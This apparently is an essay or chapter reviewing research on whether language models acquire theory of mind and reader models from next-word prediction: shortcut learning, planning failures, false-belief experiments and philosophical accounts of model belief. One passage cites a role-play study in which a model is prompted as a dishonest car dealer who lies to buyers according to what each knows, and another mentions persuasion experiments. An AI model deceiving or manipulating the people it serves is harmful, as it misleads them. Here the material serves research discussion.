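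In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on orbits, and it predicted them accurately even in new solar systems. To find out whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, they used an inductive bias probe, which gives a model a small amount of new information and examines how it extrapolates. A network that had learned Newton's law should be able to predict the forces on planets correctly from a few examples, but this one could not. An automated search for an equation that fitted its force predictions produced a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), even a transformer about the size of GPT-2, trained on up to 20 billion tokens, did not learn the forces.

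The equivalent of an ellipse for the Mill Street letter might be a rule that definitions follow technical terms in text under a newspaper's masthead. The rule would do well on most letters to newspapers without representing what anybody knows. It would wrongly predict a definition in a reply to a letter from the previous week in which another correspondent had already explained orthophosphate. A predictor that tracked what readers knew would predict that the reply omits the definition.

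Language models have used shortcuts of this sort on tests of understanding. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of pronoun puzzles that were supposed to require common sense, such as "The pipe would not go through the hole because it was too wide", where changing "wide" to "narrow" changes what "it" refers to. Michael remembers someone asking Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". By 2020 some systems were scoring over 90%, but other researchers had found flaws that made the puzzles easier than intended, and the successful systems were still failing other tests. Michael also sees a risk in Morgenstern's answer, because a sceptic who blames the test after every success is ignoring evidence.

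Vafa and colleagues' result shows that good prediction doesn't prove a network has learned what produces the data. How much it suggests about modelling readers depends on how often the shortcut fails in the training text. If ellipses fit every orbit in the data, a network gains almost nothing from learning Newton's law. Mastheads are much less reliable cues, because newspapers also print replies to earlier letters, technical supplements and articles by engineers who leave out explanations. Each exception adds to the loss of a network that relies on the masthead, so training favours a better method, although that could be a longer list of cues.

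An author's picture of the reader also differs in kind from a force. A planet's path depends on where it is and how fast it is moving, and calculating the force is only one way to get from there to its next position. An author's picture of the reader is more like the hidden state that small transformers came to represent in experiments by Shai and colleagues, where the rest of the sequence depended on that state. It influences the choice of words throughout a long argument, so a predictor that loses track of it will keep making worse predictions. *From Kepler to Newton* argues that the outcome is partly a matter of design, because a transformer's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, guide which model of the world it learns.

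### How much the reader is worth to a predictor

Knowing the reader might improve predictions and still improve them by very little. Suppose that one token in a hundred involves a choice like the one after "orthophosphate", and that a model with no idea of the audience can only guess 50/50. Measured in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, the guess costs 1 bit. If knowing the reader lets the model give 90% to one option, and that option turns out to be right nine times in ten, the average cost is

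−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Modelling the reader reduces loss by 0.53 bits at that token, or about 0.005 bits per token averaged over the whole text. If the average loss is 3 bits per token, that is a reduction of less than 0.2%.

Shortcuts weaken the incentive further. If the masthead alone moves the model's prediction from 50/50 to 85/15, it saves 0.39 of the 0.53 bits. Understanding what the reader knows would then save another 0.14 bits at the tokens concerned, or 0.0014 bits per token overall. A network has limited capacity, and it can reduce its loss much faster by learning grammar, common phrases and the vocabulary of each topic.

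One reply is that small gains add up. Over 22 trillion tokens, 0.005 bits each comes to more than 100 billion bits. That total proves little by itself, because the gains from grammar and vocabulary grow in the same proportion. But the volume of text does make the signal reliable. With the numbers above, the average difference between a predictor that knows the reader and one that guesses would reach five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) after only about 10,000 tokens. Detecting the smaller gain over the masthead rule would take more text, but far less than a training run contains.

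So the incentive is strong enough to have an effect. However, the comparison assumes that both predictors already exist, whereas training has to build the better one through small adjustments to the weights and may settle on something simpler along the way. Networks therefore most likely learn about readers late, after the patterns that improve prediction more, and small networks may never learn about them. The assumption of one token in a hundred may also be too low, because authors adapt their tone, the length of their explanations and the order of their points to their readers, as well as their definitions. Even at one in a hundred, the gain per token is about two hundred times what solving Sutskever's detective novel would give.

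### When an early word depends on a later one

A different objection concerns the training method. The popular version is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each token, it has an over 86% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. This calculation assumes that there is only one right answer, which is never true of an essay. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the objection also assumes the model has learned to predict each token well and goes wrong only in carrying out a plan. Software that checks the output and backtracks could then correct its mistakes. They worry instead that training can fail to produce a good predictor in the first place.

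They demonstrate this with a puzzle in which several separate chains of numbered points lead away from a common starting point. The model receives a list of the links in scrambled order, the start and a goal, and has to write out the path between them. A small example would be:

> Links: 9→2, 3→8, 1→6, 5→9, 8→1, 3→5. Start: 3. Goal: 2.

The answer is 3, 5, 9, 2, which is easy to find by working backwards. The only link to 2 comes from 9, the only link to 9 comes from 5, and 5 is linked to the start. A model that does this internally can then write the path forwards.

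During training, however, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, an arrangement called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 9, it has already seen "3, 5", so it can find the link that begins with 5 and copy the other end. The same trick then gives 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Only the 5 requires looking ahead, since two links leave the start. Once the model has learned the trick, it learns nothing more from the later tokens about how the whole path fits together, and it has to learn the first step from the start and goal alone.

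Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a transformer and Mamba, a model of a quite different design, both failed on new path-finding puzzles of exactly the kind they had trained on. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary training and got the scores that guessing the first step would produce. With chains five steps long, the model found the right path 50% of the time when there were two chains, 20% when there were five and 5% when there were twenty.

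Bachmann and Nagarajan think this casts doubt on whether next-token training can teach more complicated tasks, such as writing stories. Suppose a novelist has planned a twist ending and plants a clue to it in chapter two. A model that reads the chapters in order can use the clue to predict the twist, but planting the clue took foresight, and the model may treat it as one more arbitrary detail. Similarly, an essayist may concede a point early in order to turn it against an opponent five pages later. Thankaraj and colleagues note that people usually know their goal before they know the exact argument or phrasing. In the training text, the preparation comes before the goal.

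Several changes to the training fix the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan had models predict the whole path at once without seeing any of the correct answer, so the models couldn't use part of the answer to guess the rest. This worked in some settings. They also trained models on answers written backwards. Starting from the goal, every step is a simple lookup because only one link leads into each point.

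TRELAWNEY, a method from Thankaraj and colleagues, keeps next-token prediction and changes only the training data. It copies a stretch of later text, puts it between two special markers and inserts it at an earlier point. In the small example, the training answer might become 3, then 9 between markers, then 5, 9, 2, so the model has to produce a later point on the path before taking the first step. The training data mix altered sequences with ordinary ones, and the loss excludes the opening marker, so the model is not penalised for failing to predict where an insertion begins.

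On the five-step puzzles, accuracy rose to 100% with two, five and twenty chains, even when the model wrote its answers without an inserted goal. With two chains of ten steps, accuracy without an inserted goal stayed at about 50%, but it reached 91% when a model trained on insertions of varying length first wrote its own goal. The method also helped models trace an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable points in a network. On the largest of these problems, accuracy without an inserted goal rose from 27% to 48%.

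These repairs refute the strong claim that such networks cannot learn to look ahead, or that predicting one token at a time prevents it. They do less to defend ordinary training. Thankaraj and colleagues started with pretrained models, which were still guessing after training on 200,000 puzzles in the usual format. The puzzle is also an extreme case, because the goal is the only clue to its first step, while a story or an essay offers many clues. Titles, abstracts and opening sentences often state where a text is going, much as the inserted goals do, and researchers have found signs of planning inside models trained on ordinary text. The Mill Street letter states its conclusion in its first sentence, so a model can learn how the rest of the argument supports it. But an author who holds back an objection until readers are ready for it usually does not announce this in advance, so it remains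 in doubt whether ordinary training teaches models to look ahead to choices of that kind.

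## The view that models learn part of a theory of mind, and where the three views part

The arguments for and against modelling the reader both reason from what the training objective requires. A third position comes mostly from researchers who test models and get mixed results. They hold that models learn some real sensitivity to what people know and believe from the statistics of text, but that this sensitivity is weaker than a person's, shifts with the wording and may not carry over to dealing with someone directly. Trott and colleagues, for example, conclude from their false belief passages that language statistics explain part of people's sensitivity to what a character knows, but not all of it. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, describe larger models as building "partially coherent"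 pictures of a scene, which a verb such as "thinks" can disrupt.

"Partial" is a vague word, and several papers have tried to say which part is missing.

### Matching answers and matching methods

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree largely because some ask whether a model matches people's behaviour and others ask whether it matches the computation behind that behaviour. The paper treats theory of mind as a mapping *f* from a person's action *A* to the mental state *M* that caused it. A model has its own mapping *f*′, which gives *M*′. The behavioural question is whether *M*′ = *M*, and the computational question is whether *f*′ = *f*.

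A lookup table of products gives the same answers as a person who knows how to multiply, but by a different method. If the table lacks a pair of numbers, an engineer can add it, which raises the score without changing the method. Hu and colleagues worry that commercial models improve this way when developers train on the test items that earlier versions got wrong.

They also describe a stricter claim, that the model has something like a theory of how mental states produce actions and uses it in reverse to infer those states from actions. It is uncertain how often people do this, since they may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place or judge directly from visible features. Psychologists have not settled which method people use, so there is no agreed human method to compare a model with.

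Most of the favourable studies measured whether models answered correctly, while many of the unfavourable ones altered the tests to find out how the models reached their answers. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Several models correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate, but they made the same prediction when the bag was transparent, as if they had learned a rule about labels. People also did worse on altered stories like this, though not as badly as the models, so some of the errors may come from the extra complexity. Hu and colleagues conclude that the favourable and unfavourable findings can both be true, though they prefer the computational standard. For a letter to the newspaper, matching behaviour would be enough if the match held for every kind of reader, but the method determines how far the match extends to readers unlike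 those in the training text.

### Association, cause and adaptation

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish two such methods in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. An associative theory of mind links cues about mental states to behaviour. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass the false belief task. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the causes of what people do. They call it planning theory of mind when someone uses a causal theory of mind in conversation to plan how to change another person's mind.

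Their example is persuading someone to adopt a vegan diet. It helps to know whether the person cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking. A persuader who works by association may produce the arguments that usually accompany the topic, while one with a causal model can notice what is still unknown about the person, ask about it, and work out which argument would change their mind. As with Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law, the two methods give different results mainly in unfamiliar cases.

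Moore and colleagues think that o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, works by association, because it did no better than chance when it had to discover what its target knew and wanted. They concede that behaviour alone does not identify the mechanism. A model with a good causal understanding of people might still fail because it plans badly over several steps or loses track of what it has learned.

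A model can also predict someone correctly and then fail to use the prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who always made the same move. Each win added a point and each loss subtracted one. If the partner always plays Rock, the best strategy is to play Paper every time, which earns a point per round, while random play averages zero.

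The largest Llama 2 base model predicted the partner's move 97% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have scored 0.05 points per round below the best possible score. Instead it scored 0.97 below, almost as far as a random player. The later Llama 3 did better, but it still fell 0.24 short even when the prompt stated the partner's next move. A simple program that learned the game from scratch fell 0.08 short.

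These are old models, and a newer kind showed the reverse pattern. A version of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason step by step before answering, fell only 0.07 short, although it correctly predicted the partner's move 64% of the time when asked. Against partners who responded to its own moves, its results ranged from excellent to very poor, depending on the game. So neither predicting a partner's moves nor playing well guarantees the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

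The same gap could appear in writing. An assistant might correctly answer that most newspaper readers don't know what orthophosphate is, and then write the Mill Street letter without explaining the word. The correct answer would not be evidence of a reader model, because a reader model has to shape the writing. Conversely, an assistant that explains the word at the right moment may have a reader model even if it describes its readers badly.

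### What would count as a belief

Some of the disagreement is philosophical. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. They divide the question into whether a model has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

They draw on existing theories to list five conditions an internal state should meet to represent something. The state should carry information about the thing and help cause the system's behaviour. It should take part in recognisable reasoning, and its relations to other states should mirror relations in the world. It should also have arisen through some process of selection, as an animal's perceptions did through evolution.

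Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes on its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predicted moves changed to match. These results address the conditions of information and causation. For reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein point to a network that first memorised sums in clock arithmetic and then learned a general method. For structure, they cite GPT-3, which could work out the codes for blues when given numerical codes for a few shades of red. They argue that training meets the last condition because it favours weights that reduce the loss, much as evolution favours useful traits.

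These examples are good evidence that language models represent something, but they concern boards, sums and colours, not anybody's beliefs. If a model had a state that represented the newspaper reader's ignorance of water chemistry, researchers could use probes to test whether the state carries that information and interventions to test whether it affects the model's output. To meet the condition about reasoning, the state should also support further inferences, for instance that the reader will not know why the dose matters either.

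Goldstein and Levinstein also require a model to have dispositions to act before it counts as having beliefs of its own. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Other definitions are weaker. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, and finds good reasons to attribute both to many AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports that almost all the theories it considers would allow language agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose actions, to have beliefs and desires.

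Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open because a small change to a prompt can make a model behave as if it wanted something quite different. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how far a model's strategies persist when the prompt changes.

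### Dialogue agents as role players

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain the same instability differently. If the text so far presents a helpful assistant, a base model continues with what such a character would say. The character may have beliefs and intentions, as a character in a play does, but it makes little sense to attribute them literally to the system playing the part. The system starts with a range of characters that fit the conversation and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

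Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A dialogue agent gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, but it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final answer. A model could write an argument in the same way, conceding a point on page two before any particular reply is determined and then generating one that fits on page nine. The test is imperfect, since the random draw among tokens could produce a different object even if the model strongly favoured one. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that an agent could record its choice in a hidden note. Many current assistants do write notes before they answer.

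In another example from Shanahan and colleagues, a base model is prompted to play a dishonest car dealer with two customers. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model literally intends to deceive anyone. But it can't choose the right lie without information about what each buyer knows, and that information has to affect what it writes. The role-play account therefore still needs something like a reader model, even though it doesn't attribute literal beliefs to the language model.

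Grzankowski and colleagues read Shanahan as claiming that language models are just next-token predictors. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and says the question is when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A text-only chatbot cannot look to see whether a pot is full of water. The word fits better as systems gain vision, web access, the ability to run code, or a body, so it fits many of today's agents better than it fitted the chatbots of 2023.

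Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, treat whether a model has beliefs as a factual question that research on the inside of networks could help settle. Their suggestion that each conversation creates a separate agent is otherwise close to the role-play view, since both place beliefs in something shorter-lived than the network. The dispute is about whether the model believes anything, and neither answer would show that it cannot represent what a reader believes.

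### Representing a reader without meaning anything

The stochastic parrots paper could be right that language models have no communicative intent but wrong that they have no model of the reader. Someone who fills in the missing words of a stranger's letter as a puzzle may have to work out what the addressee knew, and what the stranger wanted the addressee to think, to get the words right. But that person isn't telling the addressee anything, and may disagree with everything the letter says.

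A base model could be in a similar position with the Mill Street letter. It might represent that the readers don't know what orthophosphate is, and define the word because writers usually do so for such readers, without wanting anyone to understand the letter. Goldstein and Levinstein use a different example to separate mind from meaning. A person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French has beliefs and desires, but it is doubtful that the person means anything by the sentences. They also mention Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's suggestion that a model's words may have meaning because the model belongs to a community of speakers. If so, the letter could mean something in English even if the model meant nothing by it.

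The separation is harder to maintain after post-training. Grzankowski and colleagues compare models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adapting it for children. They argue that a predictor likewise acquires a new function when developers optimise it to answer questions to a user's satisfaction. Because that function concerns the reader, it brings an assistant closer to having an aim, though pleasing a reader is still different from intending the reader to grasp a particular point.

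### Five points of disagreement

The table lists what each view predicts on five testable questions. The predictions take some interpretation, because Andreas allows that real networks fall short of the ideal predictor, and Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is compatible with almost any behaviour. The third column therefore gives the forecast of someone who expects models to rely on shortcuts. The middle position is the easiest to defend because most tests find some success and some failure, so it is worth holding only if its supporters predict in advance where models will fail.

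| Question | Prediction forces models of people | Prediction can do without them | Prediction yields part of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does belief tracking appear in pretraining alone? | Yes, and it becomes reliable across wordings as prediction improves | No, apart from cues that fail when the wording changes | Yes, but late, mainly in larger models, and dependent on wording |
| Do internal representations of belief cause outputs? | Yes, in every task where the belief matters | No; probes may find the information, but changing it has no consistent effect | Yes in familiar tasks, with weaker effects elsewhere |
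| Do models plan long arguments? | Yes, when later passages depend on earlier choices | No; each passage follows from the text so far | Over short stretches and in familiar forms |
| Does the writing change with the reader's knowledge? | Yes, even when the model has to infer that knowledge from indirect clues | Only with surface cues, such as a newspaper's masthead | Yes when the prompt states the knowledge, less when the model has to infer it |
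| Does persuasion fail when the model has to discover the reader's state? | No; the model finds out what it needs and adapts | Yes, and stating the reader's beliefs and wishes helps little | Often, though the model does well when the prompt states them |

Only the first question is designed to isolate next-word prediction. On the others, results from assistants may reflect post-training. The question about persuasion also needs test cases in which the right thing to say depends on what the particular reader knows or wants, because the three views make different predictions only in those cases. Some arguments work on almost anyone, so a model can succeed with them without using any information about its reader.

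## Whether belief tracking appears during next-word training

The dispute over whether language models can pass false belief tasks took shape in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged in them as a by-product of learning to predict text. For the version published in 2024, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks that the models could not have memorised. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children. But such age equivalents are unstable. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) puts the weaker GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old, with 93% accuracy, but GPT-4 at that of a six- or seven-year-old, presumably because the items or the scoring differed.

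Tomer Ullman responded to Kosinski by making small changes to the test stories, such as making the popcorn bag transparent. The changes should not confuse anyone who follows the story, but models failed on them. Later researchers automated the search for such failures. According to Sahin and colleagues, on stories a program had selected as especially hard, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a broad set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony and other non-literal language.

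Much of this early work used commercial assistants that had already had post-training, so it could not show what next-word prediction contributes.

### One story in sixteen versions

Three studies from 2026 get closer to an answer by testing open models, including base models, on the same 192 passages. In one of the twelve stories behind these passages, David and Marta have bought wine for a party. David leaves the wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is out, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David returns to serve it, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the".

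Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.20 (the numbers are invented). The log odds are log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. A positive value means the model favours the garage, which is correct because David missed the move. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out. If the model now gives "garage" 0.25 and "fridge" 0.20, the log odds fall to 0.22. This shift towards the fridge, the correct answer here, means the model is *sensitive* to what David saw, but it still favours the garage and gets the passage wrong. A model can therefore be sensitive to a character's knowledge and still score only 50%.

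In other versions, David visits the fridge before storing the wine in the garage, or Marta moves the wine "into the fridge from the garage", so the garage is mentioned last. The versions are balanced, so a model that always chose the original place, the first place mentioned or the last place mentioned would be right exactly half the time.

### Forty-one open models

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models from five families, with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). After correcting for the number of models tested, they found that 14 of them (34%) were sensitive to what the character had seen. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. The best model, OLMo 2 13B from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 74.5%. Its base version did as well as its post-trained versions, so the best result did not depend on post-training.

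Model size was the only property that predicted accuracy. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, while neither the amount of training text nor post-training made a reliable difference of its own. The trend did not continue smoothly in the seven larger models that Trott and colleagues also tested, most of which had about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen, but the best reached only 73.4% accuracy.

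The researchers also asked whether the statistics of language could account for people's answers. If they could, knowing whether David had watched would not improve a prediction of those answers based on the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge". But it improved the prediction considerably for every model. So none of these models captures everything people draw on, even though some had trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. The result does not rule out that a better text predictor could.

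People were more likely to choose the original place when the passage ended with "thinks" than when it ended with an action such as "goes to get the wine from the". Most models showed the same tendency, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range.

### What the verb "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the passages to 17 models from six families and found that, because of this leaning, "thinks" raises accuracy when the character has a false belief and lowers it when the belief is true. The effect is already present at the end of OLMo 2's main pretraining stage. The table restates the paper's accuracy figures for that point as how often each model size preferred the original place, which separates a general leaning towards one place from sensitivity to what the character saw.

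| Model size | Action sentence, character away | Action sentence, character watching | "Thinks", character away | "Thinks", character watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7B | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13B | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32B | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 1B model's answers hardly change with what the character saw. The 7B model almost always names the new place after an action sentence, so it gets a perfect score on true beliefs and a very low one on false beliefs without any skill at either. The 13B model scores 94% on false beliefs with "thinks", but it also names the original place 81% of the time when the character watched the move, so most of that 94% reflects a bias toward the original place.

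The gap between "away" and "watching" is a better measure. For the 13B model it is 44 points with an action sentence and 13 points with "thinks". For the 32B model it is 58 and 33 points, an average of about 46. People's accuracy implies an average gap of about 65 points, if equal numbers of them read each version. So a base model with 32 billion parameters goes much of the way towards the human result, and further when the passage does not mention thinking at all. (The row for the 13B model implies an overall accuracy of 64%, lower than the 74.5% Trott and colleagues measured. The two teams tested different snapshots of the model and calculated the probability of a word slightly differently.)

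"Thinks" probably has this effect because it is a non-factive verb, meaning that "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" does not imply that the wine is there. A writer who knows that it is there, and that David saw it, would more naturally write "David knows". "Thinks" therefore tends to appear in ordinary text where a belief is doubtful or false, and a next-word predictor should learn this pattern. Even a human reader who meets "David thinks" after a scene in which David saw everything might reasonably suspect that the writer is hinting at a mistake. The poor scores on true beliefs are therefore weaker evidence against belief tracking than they first appear. They still count as some evidence, because adults also find the true-belief passages a little harder but show a far smaller asymmetry than the models.

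Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation with a causal intervention on OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a post-trained model. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the final sentence, one with "thinks" and one with an action, and computed the difference between their activations at the last token. They call the average difference a *think* vector, and it can be added to or subtracted from the model's activations on a new passage. For each story, they built the vector from the other eleven stories, so it could not contain information about that story's objects or places.

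The intervention worked best at layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to passages with action sentences made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, as the verb "thinks" itself does. Subtracting it from passages with "thinks" had the opposite effect. The vector therefore makes the model favour the original place. It may contain more than the meaning of "thinks", since the two endings also differ in grammar ("is in the" against "from the"). The experiment also covered only one belief verb.

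### Following models through pretraining

OLMo 2's developers released its training text and snapshots of the model taken during training, so researchers can study when an ability appears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched that text for the 192 passages and found no copies. The text does contain classic false belief stories that follow the same plan, so the models may have learned the plan from those stories.

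OLMo 2 learned grammar before it improved on the false belief passages. The researchers tested grammar with sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 points of English. The model passed 80% accuracy on these after 0.05% of its training tokens and stayed above that level. Its performance on the false belief passages rose above chance only after 12.5%, and kept fluctuating. The paper describes this as about 25 times later, but those percentages imply 250 times, and the token counts in its appendix (25 billion for grammar and at least 300 billion for false beliefs) imply about 12. Although the ratio is unclear, grammar came first on all of these figures, which fits the expectation that networks first learn whatever lowers the loss most.

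Rivière and colleagues examined whether a large network or a long training run is enough on its own. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family whose models were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of OLMo 2's four to five trillion. Every Pythia model stayed around chance, including one with 12 billion parameters, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, which was trained on four trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, and they did so late in pretraining. The two families also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text. But it may explain why Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of training text, since extra text seems to help only models that are large enough.

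Passages with a false belief and an action sentence are the hardest to pass just by favoring one place or the other, because the character's absence is the main clue and there is no "thinks" to hint at a mistake. Averaged over all the pretraining snapshots, the 13B model got only 30% of these right and the 7B model 28%, though the 13B model ended pretraining slightly above chance. Its accuracy rose suddenly, at about the same time as accuracy fell on true beliefs with "thinks". Part of the apparent new ability may therefore be a new preference for the original place, although the 44-point gap in the table shows that this preference doesn't fully explain the result.

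### Keeping track of Marta

Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence of each passage to ask about the character who moved the object. Marta, for example, moved the wine, so she always knows where it is. The right answer is therefore the new place in every version, whatever the other character saw. A model that had learned the rule "people look where they last saw things" and could apply it to the right person would have no difficulty.

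At the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 2 13B made two systematic errors. It favoured the garage when the sentence began "Marta thinks", and it also shifted towards the garage when David, rather than Marta, had missed the move. The model seems to have detected that someone in the story was mistaken without reliably identifying who.

The researchers then had the models complete sentences about plain facts, such as where the object was at the start and who had moved it. OLMo 2 13B generally learned to complete these correctly before it improved on false beliefs, as one would expect if understanding a scene comes before understanding what people believe about it. It correctly completed sentences about where the wine began and ended, and about Marta moving it. But for "The person who put the wine in the garage was", it wrongly rated Marta as more likely than David throughout pretraining.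 Rewording the sentences did not remove the error.

These mistakes are strong evidence against the 13B model inferring David's belief from a coherent record of who did and saw what, since a model with such a record would correctly identify who put the wine in the garage. The mistakes fit better with a set of overlapping associations, such as one between absence and the original place, that usually produce the right answer for the story's main character. Nobody has reported the same test on the 32B model, which is the more interesting case because its gaps are larger.

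For a writer, tracking who knows what matters as much as noticing that someone lacks knowledge. A reply to the Mill Street letter might have to explain orthophosphate to householders but not to the engineers, who already know what it is. A model that assumed everyone was as uninformed as the householders would explain it to the engineers too.

### What post-training adds

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training raises accuracy overall, but its effect on the crossover varies. Instruction tuning reduced the weakness on false beliefs with action sentences. Further training to reason step by step made that weakness worse and also lowered accuracy on true beliefs. Among the OLMo 2 models, training on example responses and on preferences helped the smaller ones with false beliefs, but the 32B model lost much of its accuracy on true beliefs. Rivière and colleagues likewise found that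 the 13B model improved most on false beliefs with action sentences, but it still overreacted to "thinks".

A model that improves after post-training may have learned something new or started to use something it already had. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using short passages about the colour of a cup. In a second-order version, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and usually gave the true colour instead. The instruction-tuned version was right 94% of the time. Taken alone, this result suggests that post-training created the ability.

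But when the prompt set out the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, the base model's accuracy rose to 99%. Worked examples alone did not help with this task. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base model had the ability but lacked a cue to use it. This overstates the model's ability a little, because dividing the problem into steps is part of solving it. The result does show that pretraining had taught the model to carry out each step, and that post-training mostly changed whether it combined the steps without being told to.

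Base models needed less help on simpler passages. In one set, two people paint a cup different colours, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Base models with about 7 billion parameters usually completed "Carol thinks the cup is" correctly, whichever painter came last. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. The passages state who saw whom in a fixed form, so a model could succeed by finding the name after "sees" and copying that person's colour. Even so, the contrast with the wine story suggests that longer scenes cause much of the trouble. After four worked examples, base models that had confused a belief with the facts reached 95% or more, except for a 3B model. Base models might therefore do better on the 192 passages with examples in the prompt.

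These results are good evidence that next-word prediction alone produces some sensitivity to what characters know. Post-training cannot explain the 58-point gap in the 32B base model or the top score of the 13B base model. The sensitivity appears late in training, needs a fairly large network and depends on wording, as we would expect if prediction yields part of a theory of mind. If prediction forces networks to develop a theory of mind, wording should matter less as prediction improves. Between the 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, the gap grew for both kinds of sentence but more for "thinks", which weakly supports this second view, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

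### Larger and newer systems

All of this evidence comes from only twelve basic stories and from models that are small by current standards. Repeating these tests on the most capable models would be most informative, but outsiders cannot do so because developers rarely release the base versions of those models, let alone snapshots from pretraining. Outsiders can test only the finished assistants, whose scores also reflect post-training.

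Leading models now score high on written questions. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 8,000 multiple-choice items of 46 kinds. Models from the Llama 2 series scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. Scores on the kinds of items used in earlier benchmarks were often between 90% and 100%, so a standard false belief question no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. GPT-5.1 may have had a slight advantage because it drafted many of the items, which people then checked.

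The models were weakest on questions about what another person can see or otherwise sense, with a median score of about 20%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the models must have tended to pick particular wrong answers. They averaged over 70% on items about what a reader knows. Tong and colleagues suspect that this higher score reflects a shortcut based on stylistic patterns learned from explanatory writing.

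A model can also choose the right answer while misunderstanding parts of the story. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list what each character believes, and compared these lists with the models' answers to ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, but its lists scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing beliefs. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent. The exact score for the lists deserves little weight, because another model wrote the reference lists and a third judged the matches. Using a different judge raised the scores by 14 to 19 points but left the ranking mostly unchanged.

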